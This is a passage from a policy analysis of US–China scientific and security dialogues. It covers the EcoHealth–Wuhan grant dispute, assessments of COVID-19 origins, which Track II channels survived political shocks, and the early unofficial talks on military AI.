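Since 2015 the National Academies in Washington have also run a series of workshops on laboratory safety with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's disease-control agency and other Chinese bodies. Participants included directors of biosafety level 4 laboratories (the highest level of containment), former CDC staff and former military biodefence experts. They compared ways to run these laboratories safely and to use gene editing responsibly on dangerous organisms.

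These meetings led to closer ties between institutions. After a meeting in the United States in January 2018, the directors of the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas and the Wuhan institute signed a memorandum to make joint work easier, according to the organisers' draft plan for the next round, the National Academy of Sciences' *U.S. China Dialogue on the Challenges of Emerging Infections, Laboratory Safety* (2019). In October 2018, Le Duc and Yuan, who ran the high-containment laboratories in Galveston and Wuhan, published a joint editorial.

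At a later meeting in Harbin, the head of China's disease-control agency and the leaders of the institutes that ran China's three level-4 laboratories backed a plan for a network of such laboratories. The organisers hoped to meet again in Kunming in October or November 2019 to discuss vaccine development and research on monkeys.

All of this comes from the people who ran the workshops and were planning to continue them. It is good evidence that the workshops created contacts, but there is no public evidence that they made any laboratory safer.

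### What had weakened before the pandemic

The US government's presence in China shrank well before COVID-19. The CDC's staff in the country fell from about 47 in January 2017 to about 14, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. Most of those who left were Chinese employees, whose numbers fell from about 40 to about 10. Fewer Americans left, but their departure may have mattered more. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, found that no American staff remained in the jobs most relevant to a threat like the new coronavirus.

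Linda Quick, the epidemiologist inside China's disease agency, left in July 2019 after learning that the US government would eliminate her post that September. This happened during the trade war, but the timing alone doesn't show that the trade war was the cause. PoliticusUSA's *The United States Slashed the CDC's Staff in China Before Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), summarizing Reuters' findings, noted that two US agencies, one that funds science and one that funds foreign aid, also closed their Beijing offices.

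China was tightening its own controls. Rules that took effect in July 2019 required government approval for international research using Chinese human genetic material, such as blood samples, and barred foreign organisations from collecting it themselves.

Quick might have heard about the first pneumonia cases before officials in Washington did, but nobody can know whether her Chinese colleagues would have felt free to tell her.

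The scientists' own contacts continued. In May 2019, when the trade war was under way and the CDC office was much smaller, the academies were still planning another workshop and a network of laboratories. This suggests that general political tension was not enough to end the cooperation.

### Warning signs in the EcoHealth grant

American officials had worried about the grant years earlier. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new abilities. The pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or the related virus MERS more harmful to mammals or more likely to spread among them through the air.

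In May 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth whether its plan to combine parts of different coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the viruses were highly unlikely to be dangerous. NIH accepted this on the condition that EcoHealth stop work and report at once if one of them grew much better than expected. By 2018 the threshold was ten times the growth of the natural strain.

EcoHealth's report on the year that ended in May 2019 was due that September. NIH received it on 3 August 2021 and concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the limit. EcoHealth disputed this and said it had already reported the same experiment a year earlier. NIH could not establish whether the two reports described the same experiment, but it did not believe the work in either had anything to do with the virus that causes COVID-19.

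The HHS Office of Inspector General blamed both EcoHealth and NIH. EcoHealth submitted a report almost two years late, while NIH did not ask for it until July 2021 and had never explained what it meant by immediate notice. The findings show poor supervision of risky work, but they aren't evidence of where the pandemic began, because the auditors didn't assess the science.

### The break, from 2020 to 2025

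| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April 2020 | NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute |
| 24 April 2020 | NIH terminated the whole grant |
| 8 July 2020 | NIH reinstated the grant and immediately suspended it |
| May 2021 | The Senate approved a ban on federal money for the institute |
| 5 November 2021 | NIH requested the institute's laboratory notebooks |
| 19 August 2022 | NIH ended the institute's part of the grant |
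| 17 July 2023 | The US health department suspended the institute from federal funding |
| 19 September 2023 | The department debarred the institute |
| 15 May 2024 | The department began debarment proceedings against EcoHealth |
| 17 January 2025 | It debarred EcoHealth and its former president for five years |
| 5 May 2025 | President Trump restricted funding for risky pathogen research abroad |

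NIH handled the termination badly. It said it was ending the grant "for convenience", which is not a valid reason under federal rules, and it did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. EcoHealth appealed anyway, and NIH withdrew the termination in July 2020.

The reinstatement changed little in practice because EcoHealth could not spend the money until it met NIH's conditions. NIH wanted materials and information from Wuhan and an inspection of the laboratory by an outside team. That October it also requested risk assessments and biosafety reports.

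In April 2021, EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, pointed out in *Response to the Reinstatement and immediate suspension of 2R01Al110964* (EcoHealth Alliance, 2021) that his organisation had not set up any subcontract with the Wuhan institute under the renewed grant. Lauer, the NIH official in charge of outside research grants, insisted that the agency's right to see records extended to the groups that its grantees paid (Lauer, 2021). These points could both be true, because money had reached Wuhan in earlier years and the right to those records existed, but EcoHealth no longer had any payments to withhold.

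In November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for the original notebook entries and electronic files behind two years of experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for Dr. Peter Daszak* (2024) lists an email from EcoHealth to the institute ten days later. The institute never supplied the records, and a senior NIH official admitted to the auditors that NIH might never receive them.

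Meanwhile, NIH gave EcoHealth new grants in June and September 2020 to study viruses in Southeast Asia and Bangladesh. NIH therefore still funded this type of research after it cut off Wuhan, but in other countries.

The US cut off funding to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in stages. The Senate voted against funding the institute in May 2021, as Senator Joni Ernst noted in a later letter to the health department, but a vote in one chamber does not make a law. In 2023 the department debarred the institute, which excluded it from federal grants and contracts.

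EcoHealth tried to avoid the same penalty. It replied formally to the charges in July 2024 and proposed a settlement that September, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). The department debarred it anyway, along with Daszak, whom EcoHealth had dismissed 11 days earlier. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak After COVID Select Reveals* (2025) credited the committee's investigation for the debarments. The department said it was protecting the government's "business interests". Debarment is a judgement about whether a recipient can be trusted with public money, so it doesn't establish that EcoHealth's research started the pandemic.

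In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other "countries of concern", and in any country without adequate oversight. NIH also stopped issuing new grants that let American recipients pass money to foreign partners, until it could track those partners directly. This addressed a weakness the auditors had found, since NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute and had relied on EcoHealth to supervise it.

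### Chinese limits on data, samples and publication

On 3 January 2020, China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand over samples from the unexplained pneumonia cases to approved institutions or destroy them. It also barred them from publishing findings without permission. Officials later defended destroying samples as a safety measure, which is plausible for a dangerous virus in an ill-equipped laboratory. But the order left scientists who obeyed it with no samples to share with foreign colleagues. Despite these controls, Chinese scientists and their Australian partner published the virus's genome on 11 January.

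International investigators ran into the same problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) and Chinese experts carried out a joint mission in January and February 2021. WHO then set up a group of 27 scientists to study the origins of new diseases. In its announcement of the group's June 2025 report, WHO (2025) listed what it had requested from China and not received:

- hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients
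- more detailed information about animals sold at markets in Wuhan
- information about the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories

The investigators also wanted health records for laboratory staff. Scientists from China's disease-control agency and health ministry did give presentations to the group. China was not the only government to withhold information. WHO had asked Germany and the United States for the data behind their own reports and did not receive everything it needed. The group had no raw data from any source.

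### What is known about the pandemic's origin

Supporters of a natural origin think the virus passed from an animal to people, either directly from bats or through another species. Most of the published evidence supports this view, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). Many early cases had links to the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, and genetic traces show that traders there sold wild animals that might have carried the virus. But the assessment could not establish whether the virus first infected humans at the market or whether an infected person or animal brought it there. The virus's closest known relatives, found in bats in China and Laos, are too different from it to be its direct source.

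A laboratory origin could mean that a researcher caught a natural virus, not a designed one, while collecting samples from bats or working with them in a laboratory. Supporters of a laboratory origin emphasise that the outbreak began in the same city as a major centre for research on SARS-like coronaviruses. The Trump administration adopted the laboratory-origin explanation in the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025).

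Al Jazeera's *White House Reveals New Threads on the Spread of the Coronavirus*, an Arabic article from August 2026, compares the administration's arguments with the evidence against them:

- **A single introduction.** The White House argues that every case descends from one infection of a human. Some genetic studies instead found two early lineages, which might mean that the virus jumped from animals at least twice.
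- **Unusual biology.** The White House claims that the virus has a feature not found in nature. A 2020 analysis of its genome concluded that nobody had deliberately manipulated it.
- **Weak safety.** US intelligence analysts found that some researchers at the institute may not always have taken adequate precautions. They found no direct evidence that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the pandemic.

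WHO's advisers found no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation over natural evolution. They lacked the laboratory records needed to assess an accident properly, so they neither ruled one out nor considered it proven. They concluded that an animal origin was the best supported explanation but that the question remained open. The group disagreed even about the wording. Its Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be named as authors, and another member resigned two weeks before publication.

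US intelligence agencies disagree. A "low confidence" judgment is a weak preference for one explanation, made by an agency that considers its evidence thin or fragmentary.

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural contact with an animal | Low in the 2021 summary |

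The first three positions come from a National Intelligence Council memo of January 2025, quoted in Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*. Hart favours a laboratory origin but reports the low confidence levels plainly. The fourth comes from the *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The council and the four agencies still favoured a natural origin in 2025. But two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements by then, and censors removed their names, so the figures for this group may be out of date.

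The CIA had moved towards a laboratory origin only that month. It told reporters that both explanations remained plausible, according to CBS News. ODNI explained in 2023 that the agencies disagree mostly about how much weight to give intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. They agree that the virus was not a biological weapon.

In June 2026 the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, went much further. She released documents with an ODNI announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the NIH institute that funded EcoHealth, of helping to suppress the truth. The announcement gives no confidence levels. U.S. Right to Know judged in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe for potential coronavirus release* that the announcement claimed more than the documents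 appeared to support. That criticism carries some weight because the group has itself spent years suing for records about a possible laboratory leak.

U.S. Right to Know also obtained the January 2025 memo. Its article *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that the agencies had planned to set up a panel of outside experts. No public evidence shows that the panel ever met.

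### How scientific contacts became evidence

The two governments blamed each other. After the first Trump administration claimed that the virus might have leaked from the Wuhan institute, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman rejected the charge and told the United States to open up its own biological laboratory (Clarke and Lam 2021, *Coronavirus Research in China*). By then, anyone who had worked with both sides might be asked to give evidence.

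Before the outbreak, a visit to Wuhan showed that an American organisation was supervising its partner, but afterwards investigators could treat the same visit as a sign that the visitor was too close to the institute to judge it. Daszak, for example, brought a close knowledge of the institute to the WHO mission to Wuhan in 2021, but critics objected because he had also funded the laboratory he was supposed to help investigate.

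The workshop papers also became part of the public evidence. U.S. Right to Know published the draft plan for the Kunming meeting, a routine document about vaccines and laboratory safety. The virologists were more exposed to such scrutiny than participants in the cyber talks, who had no joint grants or experiments for investigators to examine.

Some of the scrutiny was justified. EcoHealth had missed deadlines and failed to properly report its payments to partners, and Daszak had a strong personal interest in the outcome. But scientists could reasonably conclude from his experience that any contact with a Chinese laboratory might one day require a legal defence, even if it was well documented and the funder had approved it.

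The dispute over the notebooks also shows how little personal trust could achieve. EcoHealth had known its partners in Wuhan for years, and the auditors acknowledged that the institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring before the pandemic. EcoHealth also had a contractual right to examine the records, but neither it nor NIH had a practical way to enforce the contract against a Chinese state institute.

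The notebooks were harder to get because NIH stopped paying the Wuhan Institute of Virology in April 2020 and asked for them 19 months later, when it had little left to offer or withhold. Continued funding might not have helped, though. WHO paid the institute nothing but had the backing of its member states, and it still did not get the records.

The institute's silence is hard to interpret. In a 2023 memo that Hart quotes, US intelligence officials wrote that information showing a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would be a "significant factor" in favour of a laboratory origin. If the institute had such information, it had an obvious reason to hide it. But an innocent institute might also have refused to answer, because Beijing forbade it or because its staff expected Washington to use anything they sent against them.

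### What was lost and what survived

The United States stopped getting regular information about the Wuhan institute. EcoHealth's staff had met the researchers several times a year, and NIH had received annual reports on their experiments, though one came very late. The planned network of high-containment laboratories would have provided more information, but no public record shows that it ever began work. The National Academies' website still lists the workshop series as "in progress" but gives no date for any recent meeting.

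No published figures show how many samples or joint papers were lost because of the break. A simple count would be hard to interpret anyway, because the pandemic also stopped travel and led virologists everywhere to concentrate on one virus.

Unofficial work on general principles held up better than joint research. American and Chinese scholars finished the Tianjin guidelines in 2021, during the dispute. They could do this online, without exchanging samples or asking anyone for laboratory records.

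Some government cooperation survived too. The US CDC still has an office in China, which helps train mentors for Chinese disease investigators. More than 100 mentors from provincial agencies and Hong Kong attended a recent workshop in Beijing. This is less direct cooperation than having an American adviser inside the Chinese agency, but it keeps the two countries' outbreak specialists in touch.

The general science agreement, first signed in 1979, also nearly ended. The Biden administration extended it twice, for only six months each time, and it lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years from the date it had lapsed. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies. It adds protections for researchers' safety, a procedure for disputes, and stronger terms on openness and reciprocal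 data sharing.

The data terms respond to the kind of problem that arose in Wuhan, but they probably would not have solved it. EcoHealth's contract already included a right to the institute's records, and an agreement between agencies gives American officials no more power to obtain notebooks from a Chinese laboratory. The agreement does give them a government counterpart to complain to, which EcoHealth never had.

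## Why did some channels survive when others stopped?

The joint virology work ended, but several of the talks continued. Talks need less official permission than shared research and leave fewer records to dispute. That helps explain why the virology work ended, but not why some dialogues lasted and others dropped out of public view. The best-documented survivor is a healthcare dialogue that met every year from 2017 to 2025. Its members have repeated some of their requests for years without success, so its survival is weak evidence of influence.

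### Eight channels and five shocks

In the table, "continued" means that participants met or produced joint work during the shock or within about a year of it. "No public record" means that there is no known published evidence of whether they did, so the channel may have stopped or continued quietly.

| Channel | 2014 indictments | 2018–2019 trade war | Pandemic | August 2022 suspension | 2025 trade war |
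|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official cyber talks | Paused | No public record | No public record | No public record | No public record |
| CSIS–CICIR | Continued | No public record | No public record | No public record | No public record |
| EastWest Institute | No public record | Continued | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| Belfer–CIISS | Not yet begun | Continued | No public record | No public record | No public record |
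| Johns Hopkins–Tianjin | Not yet begun | Continued | Continued | Continued | No public record |
| NTI–CACDA | Not yet begun | Not yet begun | Not yet begun | Not yet begun | Continued |
| Joint virology research | Continued | Continued | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| Healthcare dialogue | Not yet begun | Continued | Continued | Continued | Continued |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The official row covers both the Cyber Working Group and the talks that replaced it. China suspended the group after the 2014 indictments, but contact continued. The Washington Times (2014) reported that Chinese officials held closed-door cyber talks in Washington that September, and a State Department official confirmed the talks. These may be the contacts Painter mentioned to the Senate the following year.

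In April 2017 Trump and Xi agreed on four new high-level dialogues, including one on law enforcement and cybersecurity (The Diplomat, 2023). The American attorney general and China's police minister chaired its first meeting on 4 October 2017 (U.S. Department of Justice, *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, 2017). The four dialogues were supposed to meet every year, but a year later each had met only once (The Diplomat, 2018). No record of a second cyber meeting has surfaced.

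The CSIS–CICIR series counts as continuing in 2014 because it met in February 2015, although its long gap had begun a year before the indictments. It has no dated round after November 2017. CICIR was still holding such talks in September 2019, during the trade war, when it co-hosted the eighth Sino-European Cyber Dialogue in Beijing. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (2019) counted 42 participants, including officials. If the CSIS–CICIR series did stop, the reason was probably specific to the United States or to the two hosts.

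The EastWest Institute's talks with Chinese internet engineers left no record after 2013, so its trade-war entry is based on its other work. In November 2019 the institute took American party figures and businesspeople to Beijing to meet Communist Party officials, according to its *11th U.S.-China High-Level Political Party Leaders Dialogue* (2019). The institute closed in January 2021.

The Belfer Center planned two more meetings with CIISS after April 2019, but no public account shows whether either took place. The Johns Hopkins–Tianjin row uses the organisers' start date of 2019, although Zha gives 2012.

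### The August 2022 suspension

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in early August 2022 and met its president, Tsai Ing-wen. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and called the visit serious interference in its internal affairs. China began missile tests and military exercises near the island on 4 August (The China Project, *Beijing imposes eight countermeasures and sanctions Pelosi over visit to Taiwan*). On 5 August, China announced sanctions on Pelosi and her family, along with eight measures restricting official cooperation.

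China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists three cancellations, all of them military:

- talks between theatre commanders, who lead forces in a region
- talks on defence policy
- meetings under an agreement on military safety at sea

China suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation:

- returning illegal immigrants
- legal assistance in criminal cases
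- fighting cross-border crime
- controlling drugs
- talks on climate change

When American officials suggested that Beijing had overreacted, the ministry replied that the measures were justified and not excessive, according to *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi* (Wang, 2022).

No unofficial dialogue is on the list, probably because suspending official talks sends a clear message to the other government, whereas cancelling a meeting of scholars would mostly punish people who favour better relations. Unofficial talks may still have been affected, because a Chinese institute could have postponed a meeting without announcing it. At least one project went ahead. Johns Hopkins helped to organise the November event for the Tianjin guidelines, and the foreign ministry itself sponsored it.

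No cyber dialogue is on the list either, probably because none was active. But some of the suspended subjects had been part of the 2017 cyber dialogue. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank, says that dialogue expanded from cybercrime to fugitives and the return of illegal immigrants. The governments had made cyber talks more vulnerable to a dispute over Taiwan by combining them with law enforcement.

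A channel that China had not cancelled also failed during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the PLA did not connect him. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, cites the call as a warning that a hotline can formally exist and still go unused. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks in November 2023, 15 months after China cancelled them.

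### The healthcare dialogue

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and Peking University's National School of Development started the healthcare dialogue in 2017. Mark McClellan, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), led the Americans, and Liu Qian, a former vice-minister of health, led the Chinese. Drug companies and other businesses also took part. The National Committee sends the group's written conclusions to both governments.

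The group kept meeting during the trade war, twice in 2018 and again in June 2019 in Jiangyin, near Shanghai. It then met on Zoom for three years. George Gao led the Chinese side at the July 2022 session while he was still head of China's disease-control agency, which made the session closer to Track 1.5 than Track II.

Participants wrote in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2022) that joint efforts on global health had "mostly ceased". They complained that both governments blocked data exchanges in the name of national security without saying what the danger was.

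That session ended on 22 July, two weeks before China suspended the official talks. The group met once a year, so nobody had to decide in August whether to go ahead with a meeting. The timing was lucky, which makes the dialogue's survival in 2022 less impressive than it looks in the table. The next session took place on schedule in July 2023 in Durham, North Carolina, where members met face to face for the first time in four years.

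In June 2024 the Track II healthcare dialogue met in Tianjin, its first session in China since 2019. The participants wanted to discuss health while considering the security concerns that increasingly affected it. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2024), they thought China's biosecurity law and the proposed American BIOSECURE Act made joint work on drugs and vaccines risky for companies. They also reported that contacts between the two countries' drug regulators, such as on-site inspections, had fallen sharply during the pandemic and not recovered.

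Most of their proposals were ways to work around these restrictions. Researchers could run the same study separately in each country and compare the results, so no patient records crossed the border. The governments could start with ordinary drugs that both countries already knew how to make, and share summary figures on threats such as bird flu. Afterwards, the hosts held a public forum on cancer.

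The tenth session took place in New Haven, Connecticut, in July 2025, during the new trade war. The group asked both governments to exempt essential drugs from tariffs. It also wanted China to guarantee exports of important medicines in a crisis. Five of the 11 people on the Chinese participant list had posts in Hong Kong, Taiwan or the United States. This may have made the meeting easier to arrange, but it probably also left fewer participants who could brief officials in Beijing.

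### Talking needs less permission than joint research

The healthcare dialogue gives the best comparison between talk and joint work because both were in the same field. Doctors and health researchers from the two countries kept meeting although, by their own account, most of their joint work had stopped. A joint study may need grants, samples, patient data and government approval, and an official can block any of these. A two-day meeting needs only visas and permission to attend, and during the pandemic it didn't need visas.

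The same reasoning fits the Tianjin guidelines, which scholars finished online during the pandemic while EcoHealth's research with Wuhan was breaking down.

The need for government permission may explain why joint research is fragile, but it can't explain which dialogues last. The Belfer–CIISS and CSIS–CICIR meetings involved only talk, yet they disappeared from the public record. The training of Chinese disease investigators by the US CDC's office in China survived, even though it depends on both governments.

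### What the China Initiative did to scientists

Governments can also discourage cooperation without forbidding it. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors also used it against academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts rather than for spying. Several of these cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. The official who ended it said it had contributed to a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

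*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin in the United States, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 65% were worried about collaborating with China. About 45% of those who had previously won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for them.

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, distributed that survey, so scientists who were already worried may have been more likely to answer. It also had no comparison group, and it recorded scientists' feelings, which are easier to measure than cancelled projects.

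Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona designed a survey that was better suited to isolating the effect on Chinese scientists. For *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021), they surveyed almost 2,000 scientists of all backgrounds at leading American research universities. About 51% of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with about 12% of the others.

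Neither survey can separate the China Initiative from the other things that frightened these scientists at the time, including NIH investigations and hostility during the pandemic. But the gap between the groups is too large to attribute to a general fear of government among academics. This gap matters for cooperation because scientists of Chinese origin often have the language skills and personal contacts that joint projects depend on.

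The fear persisted after the programme ended. In July 2023, 17 months later, members of the healthcare dialogue wrote in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* that companies, hospitals and universities in both countries were "increasingly reluctant to work together" for fear of raising security concerns. They proposed that each government define which research it considered dangerous, so that other research could continue.

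### Money and political protection

Private funding should help a channel survive, because a government can't cut off a grant it doesn't provide, but it hasn't always been enough. Open Philanthropy's grant for the 2019 Johns Hopkins–Tianjin meeting and NTI's work with CACDA are consistent with private funding helping. However, the EastWest Institute, a private non-profit, closed partly for financial reasons, and no Belfer–CIISS meeting is recorded after April 2019, despite Harvard's funding.

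Government funding could also continue through a crisis. In February 2015, nine months after the indictments, about 80 Chinese and American experts, officials and military officers met in Beijing to discuss nuclear weapons. Pacific Forum's *The Ninth China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2015) reports that two US defence bodies supported the meeting. China had suspended official cyber talks in protest at charges against its soldiers, yet it let military officers attend a conference the Pentagon helped pay for. It evidently did not extend its protest over the hacking charges to every subject.

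A well-connected host might be able to defend a meeting when relations are bad. The Chinese partner in those nuclear talks, the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, was still hosting Americans a decade later. In October 2025 it held the 15th annual round of a security dialogue with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in Guizhou. The agenda included cybersecurity, Taiwan and the South China Sea. The Americans then went to Beijing to meet the executive vice foreign minister, a senior party official and representatives of a PLA research academy (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

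CICIR and CIISS are evidence against the idea that political protection kept channels open. Few Chinese hosts are better connected, yet neither has a recorded cyber meeting with these American partners after 2019. The Wuhan Institute of Virology also belonged to the state system, but its Chinese ties did not protect it from American funding bans, because a well-connected host can influence only its own government.

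### Publicity, video and replaceable partners

Publicity badly hurt the virologists, but some of the surviving channels have been quite public. In June 2025 Vice President Han Zheng received the American delegation to a high-level Track II dialogue and said he hoped it would continue, according to Global Times' *Chinese VP Han Zheng meets US delegation* (2025). The healthcare dialogue publishes its conclusions and holds public forums. Secrecy didn't visibly help the CSIS–CICIR series, but whether it helps channels survive is almost impossible to test, because outsiders can't tell a secret channel that is still running from one that has ended.

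Dialogues can also publish jointly on sensitive subjects. In April 2021, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a study on cyber threats to nuclear command systems. They followed it with *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, by Levite, Lu and colleagues. The first study came out during the pandemic, when the two countries were arguing about the origin of COVID-19.

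The use of video meetings best explains why some channels survived the pandemic. The healthcare dialogue met by video three years in a row, and the Tianjin guidelines depended on video. But the EastWest Institute closed even though it could also have used video, and video could not replace experiments or inspections in Wuhan. Video also does little to explain how a channel survives a trade war. Healthcare participants were eager to meet in person again, which suggests that they saw video as a stopgap.

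The strongest evidence that replaceable partners help a channel survive is the digital-economy dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which has met every year despite several changes of Chinese host. The healthcare dialogue suggests that a channel doesn't need a spare host, because Peking University has been involved throughout. Its Chinese team has changed leaders, though. Gao led it in 2022, Liu Qian led it again in 2023 and 2024, and the heart-disease specialist Gu Dongfeng had taken over by 2025.

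EcoHealth had no substitute for the Wuhan institute's records. The CSIS–CICIR talks were closely tied to James Lewis, and a series that depends on one American may fade when he turns to other work.

Some channels may have survived partly because the National Committee hosted them. Its healthcare, digital-economy and security dialogues cover very different subjects, yet all three met in 2025. Convening Americans and Chinese is the committee's main business, so it has staff and contacts ready when one meeting falls through. The CIISS talks, by contrast, were one project at the Belfer Center, a research centre that works on many other subjects. This is a guess from a few cases, and the committee's successes are easier to count because it publishes more about its dialogues than most hosts do.

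### Survivors are easier to find

Thirteen of the table's 40 cells are marked "no public record", and the most recent column has the most gaps. During the 2025 trade war, two channels continued, two had already ended and four left no public record. The share still active was therefore between a quarter, if all four had stopped, and three-quarters, if all four were meeting quietly. That range is too wide to support any claim that unofficial talks usually survive.

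The choice of dialogues in the table makes the problem worse, because hosts rarely write about series that failed early. NTI–CACDA also began in 2024, so it has faced only one of the five shocks. The healthcare dialogue is the only one in the table with a record of meeting through several shocks and into 2025.

A fairer test would be to list dialogues before a crisis, then ask every host afterwards whether its series had met. Nobody has published such a list for US–China talks on cybersecurity or biology. Until someone does, comparing talks with joint research is safer than estimating how often talks survive, because the comparison depends on what happened to known projects.

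### Does a channel survive because it does little?

The healthcare record partly supports this suspicion. In 2022 the group asked the two drug regulators to restore relations and post staff in each other's countries. It asked again in 2023, reported in 2024 that exchanges had not recovered, and in 2025 wanted the FDA to open a liaison office in China. A comparison with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2026) shows that two of the 2025 recommendations, on sharing good practice in medical AI and exchanging data safely, repeat the 2024 text almost word for word.

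A government has no reason to shut down a group whose advice it can ignore, and may even find the group useful. Kimmel similarly argues that official talks can let both sides look responsible while neither changes anything. The virology work was more substantial, so each government had more to fear from it.

But a channel can also end because it achieves too little. The American side suspended the nuclear dialogue in 2019 partly because 15 years of meetings had not led to official talks. A sponsor with a specific goal will eventually expect results. The Johns Hopkins–Tianjin partnership also shows that a channel can produce results and still last. It helped produce a text that reached a draft treaty document, and it outlasted the trade war and the pandemic.

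A more charitable explanation for the repeated requests is that they were still sensible, and the participants had no power to reopen regulators' offices themselves. If the governments do restore those exchanges, the group will have proposals ready and members who know the officials involved. Whether that justifies meeting every year depends on what the members learn from one another in the meantime, which their published agreements don't record.

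## Where do US–China AI talks stand?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. By late November neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a message about one. Unofficial talks on AI had been running for about seven years by then, but participants had published little. In November 2024 Biden and Xi said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had agreed on this several months earlier, which is the best evidence that the unofficial talks influenced governments.

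### What the unofficial talks have published

The best-documented series is run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in about 2019 and deals with AI in national security. The two teams meet in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from the weeks before the first official AI talks in May 2024, lists what the teams had agreed by then:

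- Weapons that use AI should comply with international law, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians.
- These weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
- Humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.
- The teams needed a glossary, so that each would know what the other meant.

The American and Chinese teams discussed the first six glossary terms at their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024. They compared the definitions that each government had already published for terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", rather than trying to write shared ones. This comparison is probably more useful to a negotiator than a compromise that neither government uses. Brookings planned to publish the glossary in instalments. The list of agreed positions comes from the American host alone, so it is weaker evidence of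 Chinese views than a text that both teams had signed.

Another series of unofficial talks included a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, at about the time of the official talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, and an unnamed former senior US official described it in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. In one of the group's exercises, an algorithm failed and an imaginary country's weapon killed another country's pilot. The participants realised that nobody would believe it was an accident. The former official said this helped persuade the Chinese participants, who had preferred broad principles, to discuss details such as testing.

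The group worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, then on standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. The Americans hoped to finish the testing standards in Thailand, but neither those standards nor the code appears to have been published.

The former official told DefenseScoop about an argument over acceptable error rates. A Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level", and when the Americans objected, he asked whether the result would be "One dead American?" He may have been joking. The Chinese official's presence suggests at least some of these meetings were Track 1.5. The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to brief them afterwards. The former official assumed someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans. He didn't mind, because their arguments would reach Beijing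 faster in an intelligence report.

More talks took place in the summer of 2026. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, attended several in Shanghai and Beijing and called them "very substantive" in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). She said participants were more candid because they didn't have to reach a public consensus. That helps explain why there are so few documents, but it also means outsiders have to rely on her account of how substantive the talks were.

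### Geneva and the nuclear statement

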